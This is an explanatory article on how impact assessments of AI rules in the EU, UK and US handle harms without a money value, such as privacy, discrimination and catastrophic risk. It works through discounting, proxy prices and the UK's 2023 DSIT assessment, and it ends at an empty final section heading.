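# How impact assessments of AI rules handle harms that resist pricing

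## What an impact assessment is, and why some AI harms have no price

An impact assessment is a study that a government makes before it adopts a rule, to compare the likely effects of several policy options. Governments have long written them for rules on pollution and product safety, and now write them for rules on artificial intelligence (AI). The European Commission published one in April 2021 with its proposal for the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems.

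The costs of AI rules are easier to price than the benefits. An analyst can estimate compliance costs, meaning what firms spend to meet a rule's requirements, from staff hours, wages and auditors' fees. The benefits are mostly harms prevented, and many of those have no obvious value in money. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) puts the total cost of compliance at between €100 million and €500 million by 2025. It describes the benefit to citizens only in words, stating that the law will "mitigate risks to their safety and fundamental rights".

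A fundamental rights impact assessment is a quite different document with a similar name. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and certain private firms, including lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness, to carry one out before they first use a high-risk AI system. The organisation using the system writes the assessment. For example, a benefits office that has bought software to flag suspicious claims has to set out whom the software will affect, what could go wrong for them and what staff will do if it does. The assessment doesn't compare policy options or add up costs to the economy. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, treats such studies of individual systems as one of the main tools of AI law. In the government's own impact assessment, they matter mainly as a compliance cost, because organisations like the benefits office have to spend staff hours on them.

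### From problem to preferred option

The sequence of steps varies little between governments. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer for US federal agencies, has nine steps, which can be condensed to six: state the problem, set the baseline, list the options, estimate their effects, compare the options, and choose one.

Stating the problem means explaining why the government should act. The reason is usually a market failure, such as a harm to people outside a transaction, but US agencies may also cite the protection of privacy or human dignity. A harm without a price can therefore be a reason to propose a rule. For the AI Act, the Commission named risks to safety and fundamental rights, authorities' difficulty enforcing existing law against AI systems, legal uncertainty for companies, slow uptake because of a lack of trust, and the prospect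 of diverging national rules.

The baseline is what the government expects to happen without the rule, and analysts measure every option against it. If half of all employers would test their hiring software for bias anyway, the costs and benefits of those tests are not effects of a rule that requires testing. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs asks agencies to forecast how the relevant markets will change, and to end the analysis when they can no longer predict reasonably well. This is hard to do for AI, and the Commission fixed its baseline a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. Ending the analysis early also leaves out any harms that would come later.

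The assessment then compares options. UK departments have to consider alternatives to regulation, such as industry-run codes of conduct, and US agencies should compare their preferred option with a stricter and a looser one. The Commission considered a voluntary label for AI products, separate rules for each sector, mandatory requirements for high-risk AI only, those requirements plus voluntary codes for all other AI, and mandatory requirements for all AI.

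The analysts then work out the effects of each option, including side effects. A rule can itself cause harm, for instance by leading a hospital to delay using a diagnostic tool that would have saved patients. US guidance calls this a countervailing risk. Analysts also report separately who benefits and who bears the burdens, since these are often different people.

When comparing options, US agencies should pick the one with the largest net benefits unless a statute requires otherwise. The European Commission chose mandatory requirements for high-risk AI and voluntary codes for the rest, reasoning that this gave proportionate safeguards at the lowest cost. It could not have reached that choice by subtracting costs from benefits, because only the costs were in euros.

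### Who writes the assessment and who checks it

In the EU, the UK and the US, the body that wants a rule writes its impact assessment. That body has a motive to make the rule look good, and an official reviewer in each system checks the assessment before the rule proceeds.

Commission staff write the EU's impact assessments while they prepare a legislative proposal. Before the Commission adopts the proposal, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a Commission body with some outside members, reviews the draft assessment and can send it back for more work. The European Parliament and the member states' governments may then amend the proposal. During negotiations on the AI Act, they added a duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, so the 2021 study contains no estimate for that duty.

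In the UK, the responsible government department writes the impact assessment and the Regulatory Policy Committee reviews it. The government created the committee in 2009 to judge the evidence behind new rules, not the policy itself, according to the committee's *15 years of Independent Scrutiny of Government Regulation* (2024). Under the UK government's *Better Regulation Framework* (2023), the committee sees an early version, called the options assessment, before ministers collectively agree on a regulation as their preferred option. It rates the analysis green if it is fit for purpose and red if it is not. A final impact assessment goes to Parliament with the legislation. The committee reviews this final version only if the net direct effect on business reaches £100 million a year and the options assessment either scored badly on certain points or was never reviewed.

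The committee normally reviews a regulation only if it meets a lower threshold of £10 million a year in net direct costs or savings to business. Bills below this threshold are not exempt. Because the test measures only the burden on firms, a regulation that cost AI developers little but greatly affected people's privacy would normally escape review, although the department and the committee's secretariat can agree to make an exception.

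*UK govt considers axing regulatory watchdog; signals no final decision* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported in March that officials were thinking of scrapping the committee. It was still at work on 24 November, when its chair, Gibson (2026), counted 40 overdue reviews of existing regulations in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*.

US agencies write their own assessments, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, checks them. It reviews significant draft rules when the agency proposes them and again before the agency makes them final, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* explains. Each review may take 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension, according to Ballotpedia's *Presidential Executive Order 12866 (Bill Clinton, 1993)*. Unlike the British committee, the office belongs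 to the Executive Office of the President and also checks that rules fit the president's policies, so its verdict reflects politics as well as the quality of the analysis. The duty to assess comes from Executive Order 12866, which binds federal agencies but not Congress or the states, so they can pass AI laws without any such review.

### Describing, quantifying and monetising

Suppose a government is considering a rule that employers must test hiring software for bias. An analyst can describe the effect in words: fewer qualified people will miss out on a job because of their sex or a disability. Quantifying the effect means giving it a number in any unit, such as 2,000 fewer wrongful rejections a year. Monetising it means giving it a value in money, such as £10 million a year. (Both figures are invented.) The UK government wants departments to monetise effects where they can, quantify them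 where they cannot monetise, and describe them where they can do neither. US agencies sort effects into the same three groups. A non-monetised harm is one that an assessment names or counts but does not value in money.

Analysts combine the monetised effects into a net present value: benefits minus costs over a period, with later years discounted.

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over the years t = 0 to T

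Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the monetised benefits and costs in year t, T is the last year of the period, and r is the annual discount rate. Discounting makes a sum count for less the later it arrives. The usual grounds are that people would rather have a benefit sooner, and that money in hand today could earn a return in the meantime. Take a rule that costs $100 million at once and brings benefits of $55 million after one year and another $55 million after two. In millions of dollars:

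At 3%: −100 + 55/1.03 + 55/1.03² = +5.2

At 7%: −100 + 55/1.07 + 55/1.07² = −0.6

The rule's benefits exceed its costs at a 3% discount rate but fall just short at 7%. US agencies have to use both rates, which come from the 2003 edition of Circular A-4, the guidance on regulatory analysis from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) dropped the 7% rate, but *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (Dudley, 2025) recounts that OMB rescinded that version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 edition. For distant harms, the choice of rate affects the result more than almost anything else. A loss of $1 billion a century from now counts as about $52 million today at 3%, and as little more than $1 million at 7%.

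A benefit without a money value adds nothing to Bₜ, even if the assessment describes it over several pages. The Office of Management and Budget warned in 2023 that when important effects have no money value, the option with the highest monetised net benefits need not be the best one for society. That 2023 text is no longer in force, but the primer for US agencies, which summarises the 2003 circular, contains much the same warning. Executive Order 12866, still in effect when Dudley wrote, tells agencies to include effects that are hard to quantify "but are nevertheless essential to consider". An agency may therefore let a non-monetised harm change its decision, but it must judge how much weight to give that harm, and most of the argument starts with that judgement.

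### Three obstacles to a price

In its assessment of the AI Act, the Commission labeled some benefits "not quantifiable." The label covers several distinct problems, which need different remedies.

Some harms have no market price because nobody buys or sells the thing they damage. If an employer installs software that reads workers' faces for boredom or anger, the workers lose some dignity and autonomy because they can no longer keep their moods to themselves. An analyst might know exactly how many people the cameras watch and still have no monetary value to enter for that loss.

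People disagree about whether any sum would make sense. An economist can point out that people do trade privacy for money, when they take a monitored job at a higher wage or use a free app that tracks them, and that such choices reveal a price. Critics reply that when a worker has few alternatives, the choice mainly shows that they need the job, and that an employer may not buy dignity in any case. Those persuaded by the economist will look for a proxy price, a money value borrowed from surveys, court awards or market behaviour, while those who side with the critics will want to treat the right as a limit that no total of benefits can outweigh. But a government with a finite budget must still decide how much to spend on enforcing that limit, and the decision implies a price of sorts. More research will not settle this dispute, because the two sides could agree on every fact about the cameras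 and still disagree.

Kaminski argues that regulation that treats harms as risks to manage typically assumes people will use the technology, and tends to overlook harms that are hard to count. Lawmakers may then never consider whether to allow face-reading at work at all. EU lawmakers did consider it, and the final AI Act bans most software that infers workers' emotions.

Discrimination by hiring software is hard to price for a more ordinary reason, which is missing data. The yearly benefit of a testing rule is the number of applicants screened, times the reduction in the rate of wrongful rejections, times the average loss per wrongful rejection. If the software screened a million applicants a year and each wrongful rejection caused a loss of £2,000, lowering the rate by one percentage point would be worth £20 million. Wages give at least a partial price for the loss, but nobody knows how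 much testing would lower the rate. Employers and software vendors hold the records, and applicants seldom learn why they were turned down. If the rule led some employers to return to human recruiters, the analyst would also need to know how often those recruiters discriminate.

Agencies can close a gap of this kind by producing data, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs tells those that lack reliable data to consider doing so. Until they have it, they can use breakeven analysis to work out how large the unpriced benefit must be for the rule to justify its cost, or they can adopt the rule for a trial period and collect evidence as it runs. But when hiring software rejects someone because of a disability, that person suffers an insult as well as a loss of wages, and better data would still leave out the insult.

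The probability of an AI catastrophe is unknown, and the size of the loss may have no clear limit. A future AI model could help a small group make a dangerous pathogen, or its developers could lose control of it. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, called the value of a statistical life, so pricing deaths is less of an obstacle than one might expect. The standard method multiplies the loss by its probability. A loss of $10 trillion with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year comes to $1 billion a year, which would justify a good deal of spending on regulation. At 1 in a million, it comes to $10 million a year, which would justify very little. Analysts have no record of past cases to show which probability is closer to the truth. If the loss could include human extinction, an analyst who sets no upper limit on its value can justify almost any cost, however small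 the probability.

Economists call a small or unknown chance of an extremely large loss a tail risk. Gibson and Tang, writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis is hard to apply to proposals to regulate AI when such a risk is combined with great uncertainty about costs and benefits. They think it reasonable for policymakers to err on the side of caution, in line with the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to delay protective action. They also recommend treating regulation as a real option, which means valuing the freedom to delay, expand, revise or abandon it as evidence comes in. This advice is only partly compatible with caution, because a government can revise a rule that turns out too strict but may be unable to correct a delay if the catastrophe comes first.

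## Estimating a price from surveys, court awards and consumer trust

A proxy price measures something related to the harm, such as a wage or a court award, and is useful only if the two are related closely enough.

### The value of a statistical life

The best-established proxy price is the value of a statistical life, which governments build up from many small risks. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, gives the example of people who will pay $90, and no more, to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying. If 100,000 people each escape that risk, one death fewer will occur on average, and together they would have paid:

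100,000 × $90 = $9 million

In 2014, US agencies valued each prevented death at about $9 million. If a rule on diagnostic software prevented five deaths a year (an invented number), an analyst using that figure would enter a yearly benefit of $45 million.

Some of the evidence comes from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than similar safe ones, and the difference suggests how much workers want in return for the extra risk. Sunstein, a law professor who ran the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs from 2009 to 2012, warns that this evidence is noisy. Pay depends on many things besides danger, and a car worker can hardly know how risky the factory is.

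A single figure can also miss what is worst about a particular kind of death. The $9 million, for example, leaves out the anguish of a parent who accidentally kills their own child while reversing. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles, although the monetised benefits fell at least $200 million short of the costs on most assumptions. It argued, among other things, that many victims are very young children and that the driver is sometimes the child's parent.

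This price helps analysts assess an AI rule when the harm is death and they have some idea how many deaths the rule would prevent. They can't use it to value the harm from a camera that reads workers' moods.

### What people would pay to keep their data private

Researchers have tried to price privacy by asking people what they would pay to keep their data private (willingness to pay) or what payment they would demand to give it up (willingness to accept). For many goods, the second figure is about twice the first.

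For privacy the gap can be far wider. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, surveyed 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay just $5 a month to keep their data private, but would want $80 to let others have it. Suppose a rule protected the data of ten million people and cost firms $2 billion a year:

At $5 a month: 10 million × $5 × 12 = $600 million a year

At $80 a month: 10 million × $80 × 12 = $9.6 billion a year

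The rule fails badly on the first figure and passes easily on the second. (Both sums treat the median as if it were the average, a shortcut that a real assessment should avoid.)

Whether a survey should ask about willingness to accept or willingness to pay depends on who holds the right to the data. If people are entitled to keep it private, a firm has to buy it from them, and willingness to accept is the natural measure. If firms may collect it freely, people have to buy protection, which points to willingness to pay. But a government drafting a privacy rule is deciding who holds that right, so its analysts can't choose a measure without partly settling what the rule is meant to decide.

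People asked what they would pay for privacy can only offer what they can afford, however much an intrusion bothers them. There is no such limit on what they can demand for giving it up, and a survey respondent loses nothing by naming a high figure. Exaggerated survey answers can't fully explain the gap between the two figures, though, because *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) found a marked gap in a field experiment too. The order of the choices also affected the values people gave. For risks of death, by contrast, Sunstein reports that the two questions seem to give similar figures, which is one reason to trust the value of a statistical life more than any price for privacy.

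The kind of data matters as well. Winegar and Sunstein's respondents demanded significantly more when a prompt mentioned health information than when it mentioned demographic information. But AI makes it hard for people to know which kind they are handing over. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a study for the UK government, points out that an AI system can deduce ethnicity, gender or disability from data that never mention them. Someone who names a price for their shopping history may not know that it also reveals an illness.

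An EU or UK assessment that used the American survey would also assume that Europeans value privacy as much as Americans do. Prince and Wallsten (2020) said in *How Much is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms?* that there was limited evidence on how much consumers value privacy and how those values vary.

### Court awards for injury to feelings

Court awards come closer to measuring the insult of discrimination, which lost wages leave out. In the UK, employment tribunals can compensate victims for injury to feelings, on top of any lost earnings. They choose the sum from three ranges, called the Vento bands after a 2002 Court of Appeal case.

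The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) uses these bands to illustrate what preventing discrimination by AI might be worth. It accompanied a plan for existing regulators to apply common principles to AI. The department took its figures, £900 to £42,900, from guidance by the Equality and Human Rights Commission. They match the April 2018 bands in Employment Buddy's *Increase to Injury to Feelings Awards* (2018), but by March 2023, when the department published its assessment, tribunals were using the higher bands listed in 5 Essex's *Updated Vento Bands* (2022). The current bands are in *Eighth Addendum to Presidential Guidance* (2026) by Walker and Clarke, the judges who head the employment tribunals in Scotland and in England and Wales.

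| Band | Claims from April 2018 (used in the 2023 assessment) | Claims from April 2022 | Claims from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower: less serious cases | £900–£8,600 | £990–£9,900 | £1,300–£12,600 |
| Middle | £8,600–£25,700 | £9,900–£29,600 | £12,600–£37,700 |
| Upper: most serious cases | £25,700–£42,900 | £29,600–£49,300 | £37,700–£62,900 |

Awards in exceptional cases can exceed the top figure. Employment Law & Settlement Agreement Solicitors' *April 2027 Rate Changes* (2026) listed next year's bands as still to come on 28 November. The judges adjust the bands for inflation, so the 47% rise in the top figure since 2018 doesn't mean that tribunals take discrimination more seriously.

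To estimate a rule's benefit from the bands, an analyst would multiply the award by the number of cases the rule prevents. The department did not have that number and used the awards only as illustrations. For a hypothetical 1,000 prevented cases a year, the current lower band alone gives a benefit of £1.3 million to £12.6 million, so the analyst would also need to know how serious the cases were.

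Tribunals hear only from people who realise what happened to them and bring a claim. An applicant who never finds out that a system marked them down for a disability has no injured feelings to compensate, although the employer has treated them just as unequally. The awards therefore measure the harm from a manager's insult better than the harm from a hidden software fault that affects thousands of people.

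### A £100 million discrimination scenario

The same case study in the UK assessment contains a second figure, which the department took from Frontier Economics. It starts from an estimate of what all workplace discrimination costs the UK economy, then takes the share that AI might cause and the part of that share that regulation might prevent:

£127 billion × 1% × 10% = £127 million

Both documents round the result down to roughly £100 million.

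The two percentages have no source. The consultants introduced them with the words "we could hypothesise", and the department also presented them as hypothetical. If AI instead causes 0.1% of workplace discrimination and regulation prevents 1% of that, the benefit falls to about £1.3 million. With 5% and 20%, it rises to about £1.3 billion. Neither document has evidence to rule out either pair, so the £100 million estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

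The £127 billion comes from rather indirect research, in a report by INvolve, an organisation that promotes diversity at work, and the Centre for Economics and Business Research. The department could not find the report online, so it did not specify a time period for the £100 million. Webber (2018), in *Discrimination costs the UK £127bn a year, claims study*, reports that the £127 billion is lost output per year, scaled up from an analysis of pay at more than 500 workplaces.

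That scaling depends on the assumption that discrimination lowers workers' output per hour and that their lower pay reflects this. If an employer underpays a woman who produces as much as her male colleagues, the employer gains what she loses and national output stays the same. Pay differences also have causes other than discrimination. In the same report, employees of mixed ethnic background earned £152 a week more than white employees on average.

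Another problem is that the £127 billion total leaves out disability and age. INvolve (2018) attributes £123 billion of it to gender, £2.6 billion to ethnicity and £2 billion to sexual orientation. The total therefore excludes an applicant whom software rejects because of a disability.

Even with better inputs, ministers could not have used the scenario to choose between the options. The 10% applies to regulation in general, and Frontier Economics concluded that it could not tell whether a central AI regulator or changes to existing sector rules would reduce harm more. The scenario also covers only lost output. The Vento awards measure injury to feelings, and in principle an analyst could add the two together. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology printed them side by side but included neither in its totals.

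Frontier Economics collected other estimates with much the same weakness. It cites an Australian estimate that online harassment and hate cost that country 3.7 billion Australian dollars in health care and lost income, and an American estimate that fake news costs the world $78 billion. These figures cover the whole problem, so working out the benefit of an AI rule also requires estimating how much of the problem AI causes and how much of that the rule would remove. Frontier Economics offered the figures only as a guide to orders of magnitude, and wrote that it "appears impossible" to estimate the monetary impact of AI regulation in preventing harm.

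### From trust in AI to company profits

One benefit did get a money value in the department's totals. If regulation makes people trust AI more, they should buy more of it, and AI firms should earn more profit. For its preferred option, the department calculated the extra profit in 2023 as follows:

0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 10% = £2.7 million

The 0.05 is the expected rise in trust, measured on a scale from 1 to 5. The next two numbers are based on a 2021 study of online shopping by Qalati and colleagues, who distinguished five kinds of risk that shoppers perceive. Frontier Economics judged that AI regulation would affect two of the five, social risk and security risk, which gives the 40%. The 0.12 links a change in perceived risk to a change in people's intention to buy. Multiplying the three gives 0.0024, which the department treated as a 0.24% rise in sales, assuming that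 purchases would rise as much as intentions. For UK AI firms, that is £27 million in extra revenue, or £2.7 million in profit at a 10% margin.

The department rated its own confidence in most of these inputs, with green for relatively strong evidence and red or amber for gaps.

| Input | Value | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in trust | 0.05 points | Expert opinion | Red |
| Share of perceived risk affected | 40% | Two of five risks in the shopping study | Not rated |
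| Effect of perceived risk on intention to buy | 0.12 | The shopping study | Red |
| Revenue of UK AI firms | £11,232 million | Projection from a business survey | Green |
| Profit margin | 10% | Official statistics | Green |

The strong evidence is all about firms' finances. The whole benefit depends on the links from regulation to trust and from trust to sales, for which the evidence is weak.

The rise in trust is the shakiest input. Frontier Economics based its estimates "solely" on conversations with experts and stakeholders, and then combined them in an odd way. For a central regulator with mandatory requirements, it considered six features of the regulation. Banning some AI products would raise trust by 0.25 points across the whole market. Transparency rules would raise it by 0.5 points, but only for the 8% of the market that counts as high-risk and for another 39% in which AI deals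 directly with people. The other three features would have no effect. Weighted by market share, the effects add up as follows:

0.25 + (0.5 × 8%) + (0.5 × 39%) = 0.485

Dividing the total effect of the six requirements by six gives 0.08, the figure the department used for its strictest option. But there is no obvious reason to divide, and doing so means that adding a seventh requirement with no effect on trust would lower the estimate. If the effects add up instead, the strictest option brings in about £26 million of extra profit in 2023, compared with the £4.2 million in the assessment.

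The department also modelled a second route, in which customers with more trust share more data, and that data makes AI firms more productive. This added £0.1 million for the preferred option.

The £2.7 million estimate covers only what firms gain from trust and includes nothing for patients or job applicants, so it would be a poor measure of avoided harm even with more accurate inputs. The consultants assumed that the conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets its requirements, would have no effect on trust because most people would never hear of it. A check that stopped diagnostic software from missing illnesses in women would therefore add nothing to the estimate, although a label that merely reassured customers would increase it. If a rule exposed a bad product and people rightly stopped trusting it, the lost sales would count against the rule.

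### Whether dignity should have a price at all

Some critics would reject even a carefully estimated price. Sunstein cites Ackerman and Heinzerling's book *Priceless* (2004) for sceptics who doubt that putting a money value on the loss of a life is either sensible or moral. He distinguishes three objections to pricing dignity. Regulators may not know the facts. They may have a figure for willingness to pay but think it is the wrong basis for policy. Or they may hold that dignity is a different kind of good from money, so no sum is equivalent to it.

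His example for the second complaint is access to public bathrooms. Suppose people in wheelchairs would each pay $200 a year to use one without help. Nobody would conclude that the government should provide the access and send them the bill, because disability law exists to give them equal treatment whether or not they would pay for it. The $200 may also greatly understate how much access improves their lives.

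The third complaint is more fundamental. When an employer pays a £12,600 Vento award for discriminating, the award marks the act as a wrong and does not give permission for it. In a cost-benefit calculation, the same £12,600 becomes an ordinary cost that a larger saving can outweigh. If biased software saved employers £13,000 for every person it wronged, the calculation would favour leaving the software alone. Someone who believes in a right to equal treatment will say that the analyst has misunderstood the purpose of the right.

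Sunstein replies that assigning some value to dignity is unavoidable, much as a limited budget for enforcing a right implies a price. He suggests willingness to pay might serve as a lower bound or a starting point. Another, practical worry is that readers will treat an unpriced good as worth nothing. Frontier Economics warned its readers about this, calling it "tempting" to look only at the numbers and conclude that AI regulation brings only costs.

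That is a good argument against leaving a blank, but a weak one for filling it with whatever number is available. The UK assessment had two prices for discrimination but still counted it as zero in the totals. The totals did include a small gain in profits, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for the value of the whole policy. A partial price, clearly labelled as partial, would be less misleading. An analyst could enter the lost wages of wrongly rejected applicants as a minimum and describe the insult in words beside it. Critics of pricing would have less to object to, since nobody would be claiming that those wages are the full value of equal treatment.

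## The UK assessment of 2023: a cost total with the reduction in harm left out

In March 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology assessed three plans for regulating AI and found that all three were worse in money terms than doing nothing. The department recommended one of them anyway because it expected benefits that it had not priced.

### Three plans and a baseline

Under the mildest plan, the government would publish principles such as fairness and transparency, and existing regulators would apply them voluntarily. The department's preferred plan would give regulators a legal duty to take the principles into account, and set up a central team of about 50 people to monitor risks and coordinate the regulators. Neither plan would put new legal obligations on firms. The strictest plan followed the EU's draft AI Act. A new AI regulator with about 300 staff would ban some uses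 of AI, enforce requirements for others and fine firms up to 6% of their global revenue.

The department measured all three against a baseline in which the EU brought in its Act as drafted in April 2021 and the UK changed nothing. Doing nothing has a net present value of zero by definition, even though the baseline includes whatever harm AI does under existing law. The department expected the consequences of delay to grow as more firms adopted AI.

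The table below combines the department's separate tables of costs and benefits. The amounts are present values over ten years, in 2019 prices, at a discount rate of 3.5%. Some don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Effect | Voluntary principles | Legal duty on regulators (preferred) | Central AI regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost: running the regulators | £45.0m | £131.6m | £385.3m |
| Cost: firms reading the new rules | £2.7m | £5.2m | £33.7m |
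| Cost: compliance | £107.4m | £201.9m | £6,664.0m |
| Cost: lost profit from prohibited systems and closures | £48.4m | £48.4m | £483.7m |
| Cost: harmless uses of AI prevented | Low | Low | High |
| Benefit: greater demand for AI | £35.9m | £35.9m | £56.7m |
| Benefit: clearer regulation for firms | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Benefit: reduced AI risks and harms | Low | Medium | High |
| Benefit: more informed choice | Low | Low | High |
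| Benefit: higher-quality AI systems | Low | Low | High |
| **Net present value** | **−£167.6m** | **−£351.1m** | **−£7,510.1m** |

The only benefit given a monetary value is greater demand, meaning the extra profit AI firms should earn if regulation makes people trust AI more. The reduction in harm is rated in words, so it counts as zero in the total. As a result, the net present value gets worse from left to right while the rating for harm reduction gets better. The total mostly measures how much each plan requires of firms and regulators.

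### What "Low", "Medium" and "High" stand for

The department did not define the three words. It warned that its cost ratings can be compared between plans within a row, but not between rows. It rated the plan for a central regulator "High" for harm reduction and also "High" for harmless uses lost, for instance if a ban on social scoring also stopped useful financial products. Readers can't tell from the ratings which effect is larger.

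The harm ratings depend mostly on how binding each plan is. Voluntary principles rate "Low" because regulators might not act on them. The legal duty rates "Medium" because it makes action more likely and because the central team could deal with harms that fall between two regulators. The central regulator rates "High" because firms would have to obey it. This order is plausible but assumes that stricter rules prevent more harm. The department acknowledged that evidence on whether AI regulation works was very limited, so it relied on the opinions of experts and stakeholders.

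A single row also has to cover very different harms. In its case for acting, the department discussed biased recruitment software, addictive recommendation systems, deepfakes and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work in any field that requires human-level intelligence. It described the risks of artificial general intelligence as existential and said it was "prudent and sensible" to build the capacity to regulate them. Yet the benefit tables have no separate row for existential risk. If the department counted it at all, it did so under "reduced AI risks and harms", a row among the benefits to consumers.

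### Why the department chose the legal duty

On monetised costs and benefits alone, doing nothing was the best option. By recommending the legal duty, the department implied that the duty's unpriced benefits were worth at least £351.1 million over ten years. The duty costs £183.5 million more than voluntary principles and has the same monetised benefit, but it is rated "Medium" instead of "Low" for harm reduction and for regulatory clarity. The department evidently thought those improvements were worth the extra cost.

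The government judged that the central regulator, which rated highest on harm reduction, was not worth a further £7.16 billion. This may have been the right decision, since the additional harm prevented might be worth much less. But the assessment offers no way to check, because it gives no monetary value for the step from "Medium" to "High", which could be worth £70 million or £70 billion.

The department chose this plan because it wanted more scrutiny of AI without rules heavy enough to stifle innovation. It thought that principles would keep pace with the technology better than detailed legislation, and that copying the EU would burden firms and create differences with countries outside the EU. The preferred plan would let the government learn as it went, since the central team would monitor the results and ministers could ask for new powers where regulators lacked them. The department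 admitted that this might leave some risks unaddressed for a time, but judged the delay acceptable.

In the study behind the assessment, Frontier Economics estimated that the UK could lose £3 billion more in AI revenue between 2023 and 2032 under a central regulator than under changes to existing sector rules. That is the only estimate on the government's summary page for the study. At the 10% profit margin the department used elsewhere, the extra loss in profit would be about £300 million.

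The department also rated every plan red, amber or green on growth and prosperity, public trust, and the UK's position as a global leader in AI, and listed pros and cons for each. Under public trust, it expected the central regulator's bans and mandatory requirements to reduce risks "significantly" and give consumers new rights. It said the drawbacks of its preferred plan included the lack of new rights and of new powers to fill gaps in the law.

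The department treated harm reduction as part of public trust, not as a separate objective, so a plan that prevents a great deal of harm can gain from that under only one of the three objectives. Costs to firms count twice, because they make up most of the central regulator's negative total and appear again as "large regulatory burdens" under growth. The same list describes the central regulator as likely to deter innovation, although the department's separate analysis of innovation concluded that the net effect of the plans was unclear. The department gave no weights for the three objectives, so a reader can't work out how much any of these points mattered.

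### Costs with no evidence behind them

The department said it left harm out of the total because AI harms are varied and depend on context, and many have no monetary estimate in the literature. This isn't a good reason, because some of the figures behind the total are no better supported. The department wrote "No evidence to support this estimate" beside four inputs to the compliance costs.

| Input | Voluntary principles | Legal duty on regulators | Central AI regulator |
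|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI firms that take action | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Share of firms using AI that take action | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Compliance cost per firm, relative to the EU's draft Act | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Cost to a firm using AI, relative to an AI firm | 50% | 50% | 50% |

These percentages have a large effect on the results. For the central regulator, the department estimated compliance costs in 2023 as follows:

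£48.8 million (AI firms) + £512.8 million (firms using AI) = £561.6 million

The second sum makes up 91% of the total and is proportional to each of the percentages in the last column, 40% and 50%. If 60% of firms using AI had to act instead of 40%, the central regulator's ten-year total would worsen by £3.0 billion, more than 50 times its monetised benefit.

In defence of the cost estimates, the unsupported percentages are applied to figures with better evidence, such as a survey-based count of firms and the cost per AI system from a study for the European Commission. The 40% also matches the share of AI-using firms that develop their own systems. Since a share of firms can't exceed 100%, the true share can be at most two and a half times the 40% estimate. The share of workplace discrimination that AI causes is much harder to estimate. The department could have reflected this by giving the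 reduction in harm a much wider range than the costs, but it gave no range for that reduction.

The department also treated benefits inconsistently. It left out its hypothetical £100 million gain from less discrimination but included the gain in profits from greater trust, which also rested on weak evidence. It also left out a possible benefit to business, suggesting that firms might spend an extra £2 billion to £4 billion a year on AI by 2025 if clearer regulation removed some of the obstacles to adopting it. This estimate rests on an assumed share of 10% to 20%, much like the discrimination scenario. Spending is not the same as benefit, but if a tenth of the lower figure, or £200 million a year, were a net gain to the economy, it would cover the ten-year cost of the preferred plan within about three years. Whether the total is positive or negative therefore depends on which rough estimates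 the department included.

The department did test how far its totals would move if its assumptions were wrong.

| Assumption tested | Legal duty on regulators | Central AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −£351.1m | −£7,510.1m |
| Fewer firms take action | −£260.6m | −£4,354.2m |
| More firms take action | −£519.2m | −£10,537.3m |
| Twice as many AI systems per firm | −£553.0m | −£14,174.1m |
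| 33% of AI systems are high-risk, instead of 8% | −£785.9m | −£21,861.1m |
| Smaller rise in demand for AI | −£382.8m | −£7,559.1m |
| Larger rise in demand for AI | −£265.4m | −£7,379.0m |

Every result is negative, but no test varied the amount of harm prevented. The department varied the number of AI systems and the share that are high-risk only in directions that raise costs. It then cited the uncertainty about business costs as a reason not to choose the central regulator. Uncertainty about harm could have counted in favour of that regulator, since AI might turn out to be more dangerous than expected.

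### Profits from banned systems

The treatment of bans shows most clearly how a blank entry distorts a total. The department estimated that a central regulator would put 3.25% of UK AI firms out of business, and calculated their lost profit in 2023:

3.25% × 3,388 firms × £3.4 million revenue × 10% profit margin = about £37 million

This comes to £483.7 million over ten years. The bans would cover AI that manipulates people subliminally and harms them, AI that exploits children or other vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places. The department acknowledged that banning bad practices would benefit consumers, but did not put a monetary value on that benefit.

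Lost profit is a legitimate cost in this kind of analysis if the analyst also counts the product's effects on other people. Suppose an app earns its maker £1 million a year by manipulating children and does £5 million of damage to them (both figures are invented). Banning it leaves society £4 million better off. If the analyst prices only the profit, the ban appears to cost £1 million, and banning ten such apps appears to cost £10 million.

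The £483.7 million is probably too high even as an estimate of lost profit. For simplicity, the department assumed that a ban would close the whole firm, while noting that in reality a regulator would ban individual systems. It suggested elsewhere that investors might move their money from banned to permitted AI, perhaps with a net gain, but left this out of the estimate.

The £48.4 million entry for the two milder plans is even odder, because neither plan contains any new bans. The department assumed that regulators would enforce existing law more closely and stop some systems, and it set the resulting loss at a tenth of the loss under the central regulator plan. The £48.4 million is therefore lost profit from systems that are already unlawful. It exceeds the £35.9 million in monetised benefits, so closer enforcement of the law appears in this total as a net loss to the country.

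### The defence that it was a draft

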